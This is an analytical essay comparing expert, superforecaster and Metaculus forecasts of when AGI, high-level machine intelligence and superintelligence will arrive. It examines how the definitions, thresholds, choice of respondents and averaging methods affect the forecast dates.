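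The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster 2047, as the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. Experts put a 25 per cent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance on 2065 or earlier. Before giving these dates, panellists estimated the probability that the agreement would happen before 2100, and the median was 80 per cent in both groups.

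Dropping that assumption makes the date later. Someone who held all the median expert views would put the probability of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. That probability would reach 50 per cent when the conditional probability reached 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. This is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so the date would be about 2057.

The panel might also not agree that a system meets the definition until years after it is built. A proper check would mean comparing the system with professionals in every kind of office job, and panellists who have argued about AGI for a decade may not change their minds quickly. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a related criticism of LEAP questions that ask what panellists will say instead of what will happen.

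The cost condition probably matters much less. Suppose a system first meets the standard at five times the cost of a professional. If its running cost falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it will match the professional's cost after about 14 months. Requiring AGI to cost no more than a professional, rather than up to five times as much, would therefore delay a date in the 2040s by only about a year.

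### Exams, a model car and superintelligence

Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, uses lists of tests instead of comparisons with a workforce. To count as the first "weakly general" AI, a single system must be able to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), it must also score at least 600 on the SAT's mathematics section, do well on a set of language puzzles and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, all without excessive training data. The Decoder describes the standard as what a typical college graduate can easily do.

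In the second half of 2026, the median forecast date was September 2027, with a middle 50 per cent range from September 2026 to November 2029. The same system has to pass every test, including playing an old video game, which few developers have much reason to teach a leading model. Somebody also has to run the tests and announce the result. These requirements help explain why the date may look late for systems that can prove theorems no mathematician had proved.

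Metaculus's question about the first "general" AI has harder tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, requires that "at least some humans" can meet each criterion. One criterion is a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The others cover robotics (assembling a model car), academic knowledge and programming. Longterm Wiki relays a warning that a system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to replace human workers. The median forecast on Metaculus was November 2030, with a middle range from March 2028 to October 2036.

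Neither list requires a system to outperform the best people at anything. A third Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), asks how long it will then take until the first superintelligent AI. The median was 28.1 months, with a middle range from 8 to 117. The headline doesn't specify whom the AI must outperform or by how much, so this figure may not be the time to ASI as Bostrom or the AI Futures Project defines it.

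Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, so these medians oddly place superintelligence ten months before the first general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence (357, compared with about 1,900 for general AI). The model car may also contribute to the mismatch, since a system could excel at intellectual work long before it could handle objects well.

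### A separate question about superintelligence in 2012

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that distinguished human-level AI from superintelligence. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents' median date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2040.

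They then asked how soon after HLMI there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance within two years and 75 per cent within 30. A system that matched the best experts in every profession would be far beyond HLMI but still short of this second definition. Much of the gap between an average worker and an expert therefore lies between the two definitions.

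Other surveys used the abbreviation HLMI for different thresholds. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it meant machines that do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace and colleagues' definition covers every task. A chart that plots "HLMI" dates over the years without giving the definitions compares different events.

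The forecast date also depends on the method of averaging. The mean of the 50 per cent dates that respondents gave Müller and Bostrom was 2081, 41 years later than the median. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers raised the mean.

| Question | Comparison group | Match or exceed | Breadth | Cost or speed condition | When asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
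| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | A typical human | Match | Most professions | None | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Superintelligence (Müller and Bostrom) | Every human | Greatly exceed | Most professions | None | 2012–13 | 75 per cent chance within 30 years of HLMI |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Exceed | Every task | Cheaper than people | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Exceed | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | October 2023 | 2116 |
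| Vastly better AI (Grace and colleagues) | Humans, not specified further | Vastly exceed | All professions | None | October 2023 | 60 per cent chance within 30 years of HLMI |
| AGI (LEAP) | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Exceed | At least 90 per cent of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times human cost | April–May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, for agreement that AGI exists, if before 2100 |
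| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Roughly a typical college graduate | Match | Four kinds of test | None | Second half of 2026 | September 2027 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | "At least some humans" | Match | Conversation, robotics, knowledge and programming | None | Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |
| Superintelligent AI (Metaculus) | Not named in the headline | No margin in the headline | Not given in the headline | None | Second half of 2026 | 28.1 months after weakly general AI |

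### How much of the difference comes from the threshold

Harder thresholds in the table often don't have later dates, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain most of the differences between forecasts. LEAP's AGI is easier than HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because it leaves out physical work, allows higher costs and requires only better performance than the 90th percentile. Yet experts' forecast date for it is three years later. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to be at least as good as top experts, which is harder than LEAP's standard, but the project's forecasters give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

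The effect of the threshold is easier to see when the same people give dates for several. Müller and Bostrom describe a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, who gave AI a 50 per cent chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The first and last dates are only 15 years apart. The sample is small and made up of enthusiasts, but it suggests that people who expect machines to reach one human standard tend to expect them to reach the others fairly soon afterwards.

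Metaculus offers a similar comparison, though its questions don't have exactly the same forecasters. In October 2025, the median in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027, and the median for general AI was June 2033, five years and eight months later. By the second half of 2026, the gap had shrunk to three years and two months. This is consistent with forecasters now expecting faster progress, which would shorten the time between any two thresholds.

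The choice of respondents can matter more than the choice of threshold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people answered a question with the same basic definition of HLMI that Grace and colleagues used. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the 2047 date from the researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. Most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site about AI progress, and they were mostly junior people who already expected rapid change. They also answered a little over a year after the 2023 survey, so newer models may explain part of the difference.

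In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from an AGI conference gave HLMI a median date of 2040, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. The groups differed more on whether superintelligence would follow within 30 years, which the conference group gave a 90 per cent chance and the most-cited researchers 50 per cent. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the conference supplied 72 of the 170 responses and the most-cited researchers only 29, so the overall figure of 75 per cent depends heavily on who replied. The most-cited researchers' 50 per cent is close to the 60 per cent that Grace and colleagues found a decade later.

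The threshold doesn't always explain why forecasts differ, as forecasts of the transition to superintelligence show most clearly. The researchers in the 2023 survey started from machines that were already better than people at every task, and gave only a 10 per cent chance of vastly better ones within two years. Metaculus forecasters start from a machine that can pass some exams and play a video game, a much lower starting point, but they expect superintelligence a little over two years later. Even if their idea of superintelligence is less demanding, they evidently expect much faster progress.

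Forecast dates also change a lot when the threshold stays the same. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 2036 in February 2021. The Decoder later reported that it had fallen from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. That date has passed, and the median is now in 2027. In the researchers' survey, the date for HLMI became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six.

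Müller and Bostrom suspected that AI forecasts tend to give dates about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Their own date was about 27 years away, the 2023 date for HLMI was 24 years away, and the LEAP experts' date is also 24 years away, even though the three definitions differ considerably. The pattern doesn't always hold, since HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 38 in the 2022 survey. But it is a reason to suspect that some respondents choose a comfortable number of years and pay little attention to the definition.

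Recent track records mostly favour forecasters who give earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, but METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

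A forecaster can be right about the next year's test scores and wrong about the date of HLMI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI adds that forecasters may give a late date for HLMI because they think benchmark scores are a poor guide to how close it is, not because they expect slow progress on benchmarks.
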